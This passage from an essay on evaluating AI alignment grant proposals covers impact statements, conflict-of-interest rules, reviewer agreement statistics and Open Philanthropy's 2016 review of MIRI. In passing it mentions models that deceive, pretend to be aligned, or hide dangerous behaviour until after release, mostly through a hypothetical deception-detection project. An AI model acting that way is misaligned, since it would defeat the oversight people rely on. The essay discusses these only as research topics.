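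The essay also argues that the question favours insiders. The writer once won a grant by stating, without explanation, that a project would improve reasoning in the community, but dared to do so only because they knew how the judges thought. An equally good applicant without that knowledge might have written too much or not applied. A commenter who had made grants at Arnold Ventures, a large American philanthropy, agreed that such questions reward skilled bluffers, and added that some of the most valuable discoveries, such as penicillin, came from people who were not thinking about impact. The commenter instead chose an important issue, found talented people already working on it who lacked money, and funded them. This avoids invented stories about impact, but the funder still needs some theory of why the issue matters and relies even more on judging people.

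*What just happened?*, an essay by an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, makes the more serious charge that researchers who justified their work by its consequences deceived themselves as well as others. The future could unfold in so many ways that a motivated person can nearly always find a scenario in which a project helps. One example is WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the internet, which people could call alignment research because a model that looks up facts might be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment worked on it. But WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI development. The essay recalls that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, once chose problems by asking what nobody could solve even if the challenge were much simpler, which doesn't require predicting who will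 use the answer.

The argument is about researchers and AI companies, so applying it to grant forms is an extrapolation. The WebGPT example could even support closer questioning, since an evaluator who asked who would use the model, and for what, would probably have noticed its commercial value. But if evaluators can't recognise a motivated story, asking for a theory of impact mainly helps applicants who are good at making excuses.

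Evaluators would still have to guess at a project's impact if the application didn't ask about it. They have to decide whether a deception probe deserves money more than a theorem does, and without the applicant's account of how the work would help, they will rely on their own unstated one, which the applicant cannot correct. Basic research needs different questions because its first user may be another theorist. A later section covers those questions.

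### What happened when the UK dropped impact statements

The closest thing to a large trial of these ideas is the Pathways to Impact requirement, which the UK research councils introduced in 2009. Applicants attached a two-page plan for reaching people outside universities and a summary of up to 4,000 characters on who would benefit and how, as the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact* explains.

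The UK government announced the end of the requirement on January 27, 2020, in *Boost for UK science with unlimited visa offer to world's brightest*, a press release mainly about visas. It said that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the research councils, would remove an "unnecessary requirement to precisely forecast the long-term benefits of projects with unpredictable results". The Economic and Social Research Council's *Pathways to Impact* gave March 1 as the date and said that the impact agenda "remains vital".

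UKRI gave a franker reason in an internal memo, writing that the information in the statements "does not, in the majority of cases, enable us to make better funding decisions", although the requirement had helped to change academic culture. The website Social Science Space quoted the memo when it republished Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela's *Coherence Front to Back Key to Usable Impact Statements* (2020), which proposes a way to judge such statements better.

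UKRI's verdict deserves weight because it drew on a decade of applications. But the requirement may have failed because of the people judging it, since panels learn little from impact plans if they can't tell which ones are realistic. A report for the Science and Technology Facilities Council, one of the research councils, found room for improvement in how applicants planned for impact and how the council assessed and monitored it. According to the Open University's summary, the report found that review panels needed routine access to relevant expertise.

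In 2020, Kieran Fenby-Hulse blamed the design instead. He called the statements "a blunt tool" and doubted that they had caused much impact that would not have happened anyway. He thought it was a mistake to start with a single piece of research and ask what benefits might follow. It would be better to choose a specific change and ask what people need to know and do to bring it about. A grantmaker who identifies a missing project and then looks for a team works in this order.

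UKRI changed how proposals address impact but never stopped asking about it. The University of Westminster's *What we know about changes to Impact in UKRI proposals* advised researchers that the main case for support would now have to explain who would benefit. UKRI's *What to include in your application* still tells environmental scientists to consider how they might achieve impact and to include this where a call requires it. Research Professional News reported that UKRI opened a consultation on the role of impact in proposals two years after the change.

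The UK case is therefore good evidence against requiring every discipline to write a long, separate statement for generalist panels to score, but weaker evidence against a short question from an alignment funder. Such a funder has one main purpose, and its evaluators may know the few companies and institutes that could use a result, and can phone them.

### Better ways to ask

*Grant applications and grand narratives* suggests several changes to the forms. Funders could ask separately why the applicant wants to do the project and how it reduces risk. They could let a respected colleague explain the wider benefit, or promise to ask follow-up questions so that nobody feels obliged to defend every step in advance. They could also publish a list of intermediate goals that applicants may take for granted. With such a list, the probe team would have to show only that it could detect deception more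 reliably, and the funder would take responsibility for the claim that better detection reduces risk. Open Philanthropy's list of 21 research areas worked partly this way. But if the funder is wrong about a goal, it will repeat the mistake in every grant that relies on it.

Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela would judge a proposal by how firmly its early choices commit the researchers to producing something usable. A question that came from a user affects the work from the start, whereas applicants can easily change a promise about what they will do at the end. For example, applicants might design a probe around the number of false alarms a developer's monitoring team told them it could handle. That would be better evidence than a promise to "share findings with industry". The approach suits projects with an identifiable user and helps less with theoretical work.

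The essay also suggests asking applicants to describe outcomes at several levels of luck, namely the 5th percentile, the median, and the 99th and 99.9th percentiles. For the deception probe, the 5th percentile might be a method that fails its first serious test, and the median a publication that no developer uses. Preventing serious harm has a probability of 0.012, so it appears only around the 99th percentile. An applicant who must describe "the impact" in three sentences will naturally describe that outcome, and a reviewer may mistake it for a forecast. Asking for all four levels lets the applicant describe the ambition honestly and gives the funder a median result to check two years later.

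## Expert review in a small field

An applicant can have a convincing theory of impact and a poor research plan. For the deception probe, funders still need experts to judge whether the training examples resemble deception a model would produce in practice, whether the team compares its method with the right alternatives, and whether $400,000 is enough. In alignment, these experts usually know the applicants.

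### Who is qualified to review

The best reviewer for the probe would be someone who has built one. That person probably works at one of a few universities, non-profits and AI companies, and may well have co-written a paper with someone on the team or applied to the same funder. Former colleagues may overrate people they like, while competitors may be too harsh and also get to read an unpublished idea. A grantmaker who funded the team's last project has an incentive to believe it went well.

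LTFF's managers included working alignment researchers such as Adam Gleave and Evan Hubinger, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, an essay by its former chair. The fund needed more of this expertise because applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023.

Funders also share staff. For about two years, LTFF's chair worked at Open Philanthropy while it supplied a substantial part of LTFF's budget. In 2023 calebp, who ran EA Funds, announced that the two organisations would separate, partly to make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Before that, an applicant rejected by both funders might have taken the rejections as two independent judgments when one person had influenced both.

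Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which helps carry out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, has a formal procedure for consulting insiders. SFC can refuse to handle a grant it considers harmful. In 2026 it invited organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants, according to the Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). The panel's nine members include the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Members answer "positive", "negative" or "abstain", and SFC can ignore their answers.

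SFC wanted organisations that work in the same area as the applicants because they understand it, but they may also compete with the applicants for money. FAR.AI, for example, was recommended for $919,000 in SFF's 2025 round. Five of the nine members are anonymous, and SFC normally tells SFF's evaluators only how many opinions were positive or negative. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a negative opinion came from a rival.

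### Conflict-of-interest rules

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates or recommends grants to keep a disclosure list of family members, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors, sources of income and other relationships that might overlap with their work, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends what to do. The investigator may only have to tell the people who approve the grant, or the foundation may bring in an independent reviewer or take the investigator off the case. The policy also bars staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list and generally discourages them from joining grantees' boards. The 2025 version, Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, had no section on boards.

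The legal team considers, among other factors, whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available, so the rule is weaker in a small field. A friendship that would remove an investigator from a global health grant might lead only to disclosure in alignment. The named categories also cover personal and financial ties rather than opinions. Someone who has spent five years on interpretability has an obvious stake in a proposal that calls interpretability a dead end, but would have to list that stake under "any other interests", if at all.

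LTFF tried to define the boundaries more exactly. One of its managers published a draft policy in 2020, *Request for feedback*, which sorted relationships by what a manager would have to do about them:

| Manager's tie to the applicant | What the draft required |
|---|---|
| Close family, or a romantic relationship that was current or had ended within a year | Withdraw from the vote |
| An earlier romantic relationship, or a shared home | Tell the other managers, and tell the public if the fund made the grant |
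| A close friendship (about four hours a month together), or a significant joint project (at least $10,000 at stake or over 50 hours of work) | Disclose it, with no need to withdraw |
| An ordinary friendship | Nothing |

One commenter found this much too lax and wanted managers to withdraw from decisions about close friends and current collaborators. The manager who wrote the draft replied that recusal usually did more harm than good. A single manager investigated most of LTFF's grants while the others gave basic oversight, so if that manager withdrew, often nobody else had the expertise to evaluate the project. The fund would then be much less likely to support it, which would give applicants a reason to avoid getting to know grantmakers.

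Another commenter suggested that the recused manager could still tell the others what they knew, and the others would then have to investigate properly. The author doubted that a loosely connected committee could do this, because in the author's experience people who withdraw also stop arguing for the grant. The author preferred that colleagues examine such grants harder and veto the bad ones. But that needs the same scarce attention as a second investigation, and if the colleagues are too busy to do it, nobody may notice. According to *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, in 2019 managers noted conflicts in the voting spreadsheet, the others decided whether the conflicted manager should withdraw, and any manager could veto a grant.

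SFF loses less by recusing people because a project needs only one enthusiastic evaluator. In an earlier round that gave out $9.6 million, the Recommenders declared their conflicts and voted on them. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not direct money to the organisation. Other Recommenders could still fund it.

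In the 2025 round, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) were two of the six Recommenders on the Main Track. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that the Main Track recommended $46,000 for MIRI, while the three Recommenders on the separate Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000, about 97% of MIRI's total. Most of that depended on MIRI raising matching donations. The difference is consistent with a rule that stopped Bourgon and Soares from funding their own institute, but it could also mean that the other four Main Track Recommenders were unenthusiastic about MIRI.

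Reviewers who are recused from their own organisation's application may still vote on competing ones, and every rejection leaves more money for the other applicants. The Science for Progress Initiative, a programme of the research network J-PAL that funds studies of how science works, therefore bars anyone who has submitted a proposal from reviewing any proposal in that round. Under its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, the chairs can still ask a conflicted expert for a written review, but they must label it and cannot count it towards the minimum number of reviews. If fewer than two board members are free of conflicts, the two least conflicted vote.

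This arrangement would suit an alignment funder well. The funder could still use an insider's knowledge, the voters would know where it came from, and the process allows for the possibility that nobody neutral is left. It would also bar many researchers from voting because their own organisations need money, so the funder would have to find other voters.

UK AISI also checked for conflicts in the Alignment Project, but its answers to applicants do not explain what counted as one.

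Anonymity lets reviewers criticise an applicant's organisation more freely, even if they may want a job there next year. Three of SFF's twelve Recommenders in 2025 kept their names private. But applicants who don't know who reviewed them can't point out a conflict of interest or correct a mistake. *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* reports that several applicants were told an anonymous person had vetoed them and that the fund could not say who or why. These are second-hand accounts from one side. A funder could avoid the worst of this problem by passing on the objection without the reviewer's name.

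Hiding the applicant's name from the reviewer works less well in a small subfield, because an expert can often guess who wrote a proposal. Someone at the funder also has to know who the applicant is to judge the team.

### How much reviewers agree

Medical research has far more qualified reviewers than alignment, and they still disagree. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research. They compared the scores and written critiques of 43 reviewers who worked from the same set of 25 applications. Neither the scores nor the critiques showed agreement about quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. One reason, according to Hamilton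 (2018) in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, is that different reviewers turned the same number of weaknesses into different scores, although each reviewer was individually consistent.

The sample made agreement harder to find. NIH had funded all of these applications, either immediately or after a revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. Pier and colleagues therefore tested whether reviewers could separate excellent proposals from good ones, which is harder than separating good from bad. An alignment funder faces a similar task after its first screening has removed the weakest applications, as UK AISI's had by the time its panel met. Reviewers should agree more during that first screening, where quality varies more.

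The same research group also studied what happens when reviewers meet. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 at first. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within each panel, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Discussion had led each panel to a shared view that was unrelated to the other panels' views. A funder with only one panel would have concluded that its experts agreed, because it could not have seen the disagreement between panels.

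A much larger study gives less extreme figures. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. It estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from the reviewers or chance. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Earlier studies had found similar values. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) found a reliability of 0.26 in 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. At the US National Science Foundation, which also funds computer science and mathematics, reliability was between 0.17 and 0.37.

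Nobody has published a comparable figure for alignment proposals. Around 0.2 seems a reasonable guess, but it could be lower because alignment researchers disagree about which problems matter as well as about methods.

### What more reviewers would achieve

Averaging several reviews cancels some of the individual error. Suppose each score is the sum of the proposal's quality and an error that is unrelated from one reviewer to the next. If quality accounts for a share *r* of the variation in single scores, error accounts for 1 − *r*. Averaging *k* reviews divides the error part by *k*, so the reliability of the average is

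*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. The table uses *r* = 0.2 and also gives the number of reviews needed for 101 full applications, as many as the Alignment Project had in its first round.

| Reviewers per proposal | Reliability of the average | Reviews for 101 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 101 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 303 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 505 |
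| 12 | 0.75 | 1,212 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 1,616 |

Researchers commonly call a reliability of 0.75 "good". Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that the Norwegian funders, which had three to five reviewers for each application, would need 8 to 14 to reach it. If each expert read ten proposals, an alignment funder with 101 applications would need about 30 experts for three reviews each and about 120 for twelve. It would be hard to find 120 qualified people, especially without ties to the applicants.

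Reviewers' scores can also be reliable without being accurate, because reviewers can share a mistake. For example, 16 reviewers might all have trained in the same research group, with quality accounting for 20% of the variation in each one's scores, the group's shared taste for 20%, and individual error for 60%. Any two reviewers' scores would correlate at 0.4, and the formula would give the average of all 16 a reliability of 0.91. But quality would explain only 46% of the variation in that average, because averaging reduces individual error but not the effect of shared taste. With five reviewers whose errors were unrelated, quality would explain 56%, even if it still accounted for only 20% of the variation in each one's scores.

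These invented numbers illustrate a reason to include reviewers from outside the applicant's circle, even when each outsider knows no more than an insider. The benefit shrinks if all the outsiders come from one field, because they will share tastes too.

### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers could disagree often and still pick better projects on average. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined about 130,000 NIH grants and found that better scores went with better results, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review of the evidence. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-up patents.

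Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the data and found that the scores predicted results only for the top 2% of applications. Among grants in the best 20%, a randomly chosen more productive grant would have a better score than a randomly chosen less productive one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. NIH usually has to set its cut-off somewhere between the top 10% and the top 20%, so the scores are least reliable in the range where they most affect which applications are funded.

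The two analyses are compatible, because reviewers can recognise exceptional proposals and reject poor ones and still be close to guessing about those in between. Neither finding applies directly to alignment research, because citations and patents are poor measures of whether research made AI safer. Both analyses also cover only projects that NIH funded, so they cannot show what rejected projects would have produced.

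This weakness may matter less for an alignment funder with plenty of money than for NIH, because such a funder can support most proposals that are good enough. Its reviewers then have to separate acceptable proposals from poor ones, rather than excellent from very good. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* offers some support for this. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of cases for the poorer applications, but only 33–35% for the top ones. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because when few applications pass, even reviewers who scored at random would agree more often on rejections than on acceptances.

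### Insiders and outsiders

Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) addresses the choice between informed and impartial reviewers most directly. Li looked at NIH committees whose members had cited an applicant's earlier work, which suggests they worked on related subjects. These members favoured applicants in their own area, but they were also better at telling strong projects from weak ones. The gain from their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so a rule excluding them could have made NIH's choices worse.

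This partly supports the LTFF manager who resisted recusal. The many members of an NIH committee can outvote a biased colleague, but at a fund where one person investigates and the others only observe, the same bias could decide the grant. Li also measured a shared research interest, a much weaker tie than sharing a house or having worked together for years.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, a 2016 paper by Boudreau and colleagues, appears to contradict Li. They randomly assigned proposals at a research university to reviewers, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise and to highly novel ones. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that closeness caused the lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues thought self-interest was a poor explanation and attributed the pattern to limits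 in how people judge new ideas. An expert may see more problems in a familiar subject.

The setting may explain the difference between the two studies. An NIH committee member can speak up for an applicant whose work they respect, whereas the reviewers in the experiment scored alone. If so, an alignment funder should expect insiders to be harsh in written reviews and generous in meetings, and should collect their scores before they talk.

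The penalty for novelty is a bigger worry, because many alignment funders say they want unusual ideas. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* found a similar penalty for risk. Participants read a written assessment of a proposal and scored the proposal on NIH's scale, where 1 is best. The average was 1.95 for the standard version and 3.49 for a version that described a risky approach, although innovation scores hardly differed. Readers also disagreed more about the risky version. About 55% gave the standard proposal its most common score, compared with 30% for the risky one. A risky proposal therefore starts at a disadvantage, and its score depends more on who reads it.

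More expertise doesn't seem to produce more agreement. Hesselberg and colleagues expected hand-picked specialists to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed about 15% more. Specialists may notice disputed points that others miss, or funders may have sent them the most complicated applications. Disagreeing more doesn't make specialists worse judges, but a funder who consults only one won't learn where others would disagree.

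Reviewers from adjacent fields have fewer ties to the applicants. A statistician can check whether the deception probe's test is sound without having an opinion on AI risk, but may not see why a modest result about deception deserves $400,000. Open Philanthropy had a similar problem when it asked outsiders to review MIRI's research in 2016. The obvious remedy is to have the statistician judge the method and an alignment researcher judge whether success would matter, so that the grantmaker doesn't average in guesses.

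### What a field short of reviewers can do

A funder can start by giving more reviews to the close cases. If it got two reviews for each of 101 proposals and six more for each of the 30 closest cases, it would need 382 reviews, compared with 808 if every proposal got eight. Scores for the close cases would have a reliability of 0.67 instead of 0.33 (again with *r* = 0.2). However, a score from two reviewers is a poor guide to which cases are close, so the funder should define "close" broadly and include any proposal on which the two reviewers strongly disagreed. *Peer Review of Grant Applications* (Giraudeau, Leyrat et al., 2011) proposes a simple statistical method for identifying proposals with such disagreements.

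Reviewers could also rank the proposals they read. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* compares the two methods in a two-stage programme. Ranking had a reliability of 0.59 against 0.54 for rating in the first stage, and 0.38 against 0.25 in the second. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the second-stage improvement equals the gain from adding 84% more reviewers. Ranking took little extra work, because the reviewers mainly had to break ties, which affected about 30% of their applications. It works best when each reviewer reads a fair number of similar proposals, so it would help less if one person read a single theory proposal and four experiments.

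Training reviewers or correcting for strict ones looks less promising. In the Norwegian data, adjusting every score for the reviewer's usual severity would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%, because most of the disagreement came from how individual reviewers read individual proposals. Hesselberg and colleagues expect more from clearer criteria, example scores and more time for each review, though they warn that the gains would be small. Disagreement was about 6% lower among reviewers with an in-depth role than among ordinary panel members. For the probe, a clear criterion might be whether the team will test it on a kind of deception absent from its training examples, which reviewers can judge more consistently than whether the approach is "excellent".

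Funders could save experts' time by sharing reviews, as grantmaking.ai's public opinions already allow. But if three funders rely on the same review, they will all repeat its mistakes, and their three rejections may reflect only one reader's opinion. Each funder should therefore form its own first judgement before reading anyone else's.

A funder could send 20 proposals to two separate panels to learn how much its decisions depend on the choice of reviewers. If each panel approved 60% of them at random, they would still agree on about 52% (0.6² + 0.4²), so agreement on 11 of the 20 would be barely better than chance, while agreement on 17 would be encouraging. Hesselberg and colleagues consider duplicate panels the most direct test but usually too expensive. With three reviewers on the second panel, 20 proposals would require 60 extra reviews. If the panels agreed no more often than chance,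 the funder might consider choosing among the middling proposals by lottery.

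## Judging conceptual and theoretical proposals

Before starting work, the team proposing the deception probe can tell a funder which models it will use, which kinds of lies it will train on and what accuracy it would regard as failure. This gives reviewers a specific design to examine, though they may dislike it. Halfway through the grant, someone can check whether the probe still works on larger models.

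The probe also depends on what it means for a model to represent a statement as false. A theorist might ask for $240,000 over two years to find a good definition. The application can't describe the definition, because finding it is most of the project. A promise of "a definition by month 9 and a theorem by month 15" would be mostly made up. The project might also end with a proof that no definition can do everything people want, which could save other researchers years but would look like failure in a progress report. Even if the theorist produces a definition, no single test will show that it is right. Other researchers have to find it useful, and that may take longer than the grant lasts.

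### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI in 2016

In 2016, Open Philanthropy considered a large grant to MIRI and published an unusually full record of its evaluation. MIRI's main programme, "agent foundations", studied in theory how a highly capable AI system should reason and make decisions. Open Philanthropy found few people who were clearly qualified to assess this work, partly because MIRI was outside academia and its research often did not fit any academic subfield.

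MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months. To learn what an additional researcher might contribute, Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff. This also avoided older work on which Paul Christiano, one of the foundation's technical advisers, might have collaborated. Four of the results concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to settle. The fifth concerned how a system could reason reliably about programs like itself.

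Christiano and three other advisers (Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) split up the four papers, with two advisers reading each one. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student gave outside reviews. No outsider saw the remaining result, on "logical induction", because MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed it after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a full day.

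Most reviewers found MIRI's work nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers.

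Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant so far. Most of the reasons had little to do with the papers. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with describing, early and in detail, the problem of giving AI systems the right values. It also wanted people with unusual views in a small field, and regarded part of the money as payment for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. It doubted its own verdict too, since Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic adviser. After twelve reviewers and a hundred hours of study, the foundation still thought it could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it chose one that would signal its attitude.

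### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains several kinds of disagreement, some of which a funder can easily settle by checking the literature and the proofs. One paper was about making predictions when the correct answers arrive after longer and longer delays. An outside reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two, and knew of no earlier work on delays without an upper limit. Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. The second reviewer also listed earlier work that allowed unlimited delays, and found errors in the proof of a key lemma. MIRI accepted that the proof was lax and posted corrections.

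Relevance was much harder to settle. The reviewers' favourite paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, considered software that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version must check its own successor in the same way, and so on. Gödel's incompleteness theorems prevent a consistent logical system of this strength from proving its own consistency, so a program can't just prove that its own way of checking proofs is trustworthy. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tool that supports any chosen number of such checks, but each extra one requires stronger mathematical assumptions.

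The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world could have begun this project immediately, and called the results "an important milestone". One of Open Philanthropy's advisers thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" for safety because they expected advanced AI to rely on heuristics rather than on proving theorems. A second adviser rated it "fairly typical". They thought its assumptions were moderately less plausible than those behind some other safety research, but the argument from them to safety was significantly stronger.

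These ratings combine two judgements that a funder should collect separately: whether the problem will turn out to be real, and how much the work would help if it did. A proposal with a 5% chance of addressing a real problem and a 60% chance of solving it has the same 3% overall chance of success as one with chances of 20% and 15%. But a funder who doubts the 5% should consult people who forecast AI development, and one who doubts the 60% should consult a logician.

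Reviewers and researchers also disagreed about what counts as progress. In "Inductive Coherence", MIRI researchers looked for a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. For example, nobody knows the 10^100th decimal digit of π, so a sensible reasoner might give each of the ten digits a probability of about 1/10 and make sure that the probabilities add up to 1. An outside reviewer saw no reason to think the paper had chosen the right properties for such a reasoner, and pointed out that its algorithm was too slow to be practical. An adviser objected that the paper's guarantees described only what a system would do given enough time. The adviser preferred work like a recent correction for systematic overoptimism in a popular learning algorithm.

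MIRI's Nate Soares replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). He considered even a hopelessly slow algorithm an advance, because earlier theories of ideal reasoning could not run on any computer, however fast. He agreed that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor the paper on delays was compelling alone. MIRI was interested in them because the simplest way to respect logical relationships turned out to conflict with the simplest way to learn from observed patterns, and attempts to combine the two had led to logical induction. Someone who reviewed only one of the two papers could hardly have seen this, so a funder assessing a theoretical programme should give at least one reviewer the whole series.

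Before the reviews began, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had taken a more radical position. Yudkowsky expected the ideas that eventually made AI safe to have cores so simple that a reviewer would think "Oh I could have thought of that," and saw difficult proofs as a sign that researchers were still confused. Yudkowsky's example was a switch for turning an AI system off. People had joked that holding the switch might be dangerous, and Yudkowsky considered it progress to recognise that nobody knew how to make a system indifferent to the switch's use, even though the first proposed solution failed completely. If Yudkowsky was right, Open Philanthropy misled itself by asking reviewers how hard the results would be to derive. However, trivial ideas also look simple, so a funder who accepted this argument would need some other test to reject them.

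Soares traced most of the remaining disagreement to MIRI's beliefs that aligning a system more capable than people would be very hard without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and that basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI came first. Ten years later, the most capable systems are products of deep learning, as Open Philanthropy's advisers assumed they might be. That outcome counts against MIRI's hope of changing the kind of AI companies build. It doesn't show that anyone can make such systems safe without the understanding MIRI wanted, and reviewing a mathematics paper couldn't have shown that either.

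### Forecasts of the reviews, and the larger grant in 2017

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict the reviews before sending out the papers. Soares gave these probabilities for the outside reviewers' verdicts:

| Subject of the paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that checks its successors | 10% | 65% | 25% | The only outside reviewer praised it |
| Probabilities for unproved statements | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither outside reviewer was impressed |
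| Predictions with delayed answers | 8% | 57% | 35% | Both outside reviewers were critical |
| Approximate algorithms | 25% | 35% | 40% | Inside and outside reviews were very mixed |

MIRI also warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If so, a lukewarm review was only weak evidence of a lack of progress. Suppose a funder thinks a programme has a 50% chance of having made real progress, and an outside reviewer praises real progress 20% of the time and empty work 10% of the time. A lukewarm review lowers the funder's estimate only to 47%, but praise raises it to 67%.

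A favourable review of this kind was the main reason Open Philanthropy (2017) changed its mind and gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, which aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The reviewer, a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, was very positive about logical induction and had an outstanding reputation in the field and with at least one of the foundation's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone as qualified who was as excited. It had also made several other grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

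Taken together, the advisers' opinions still left the foundation sceptical, but it had become more confident that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder hoping for a few very large successes can reasonably support research with such a chance. The foundation also said that it would not generally make a comparable grant to any laboratory because of one review. MIRI's distinctive perspective and long record of work on AI risk were also part of the case for the grant.

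A funder who keeps asking experts until one is enthusiastic will usually succeed, even if the research is worthless. If each of 12 experts has a 10% chance of being excited by worthless research, the chance that at least one will be excited is 72% (1 − 0.9^12). Open Philanthropy reduced this risk by looking for someone with very specific qualifications. A funder could reduce it further by choosing the reviewers in advance and recording every answer. The earlier decision also rested on incomplete evidence, because logical induction, which MIRI thought was more impressive than its older work, was the one result that no outsider had reviewed in 2016.

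### High-bar theory in the 2025 guide

By 2025 Open Philanthropy no longer treated theory as a single category. It said it set a high bar for both conceptual research and new approaches to aligning superintelligence because each topic was promising in the abstract but had a disappointing history, and because it might "lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals".

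The conceptual topics included how likely dangerous misalignment is to arise without anyone intending it, how to tell whether a model is aligned or only pretending to be, and when people could safely hand alignment research over to AI systems. Applicants had to engage deeply with existing arguments and have a record of writing clearly on complex subjects. Anyone studying the nature of agency also needed a strong record of progress in philosophically difficult areas, and the foundation preferred that such work connect to experiments where possible. Applicants proposing a new approach to superintelligence had to explain how it would, if it succeeded, deal with threats such as a model hiding dangerous behaviour until after its release. They also had to argue that the central problems were tractable and that they could get some feedback from the real world.

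Two other theoretical areas had no such warning. One was the study of inductive biases, the tendencies that make training find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Applicants could propose pure theory, but they had to avoid relying heavily on unrealistic assumptions and check that real neural networks didn't commonly violate their claims. The other was estimating how often a model will do something very rare, a favourite topic for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds. Open Philanthropy liked cases where researchers could also measure the rate by brute force. For instance, if a model misbehaves once in 100,000 runs, a team can run it 10 million times, count about 100 failures, and compare that rate with its theoretical estimate.

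In both areas, a mathematician's ideas can be shown to be wrong within the period of a grant, which was mostly not possible in agent foundations. But the lack of experiments can't fully explain the high bar, because the third high-bar area, designing language models that are easier to interpret, involves building and testing models. The foundation seems to have set a high bar for topics that clever people had worked on for years without much progress, whatever methods they used.

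Setting a higher bar does little to make up for missing expertise. If 10 of 100 proposals are good and the evaluators can't tell which, funding 5 instead of 20 saves money, but the expected share of good ones stays at 10% and their expected number falls from 2 to 0.5. To choose better, the funder has to find someone who can judge the work. The Alignment Project set no higher bar for theory and funded work such as Bergemann and Morris's. But it asked for tangible outputs, and a theorist can meet that demand more easily by promising papers than by promising discoveries.

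### Backing the researcher

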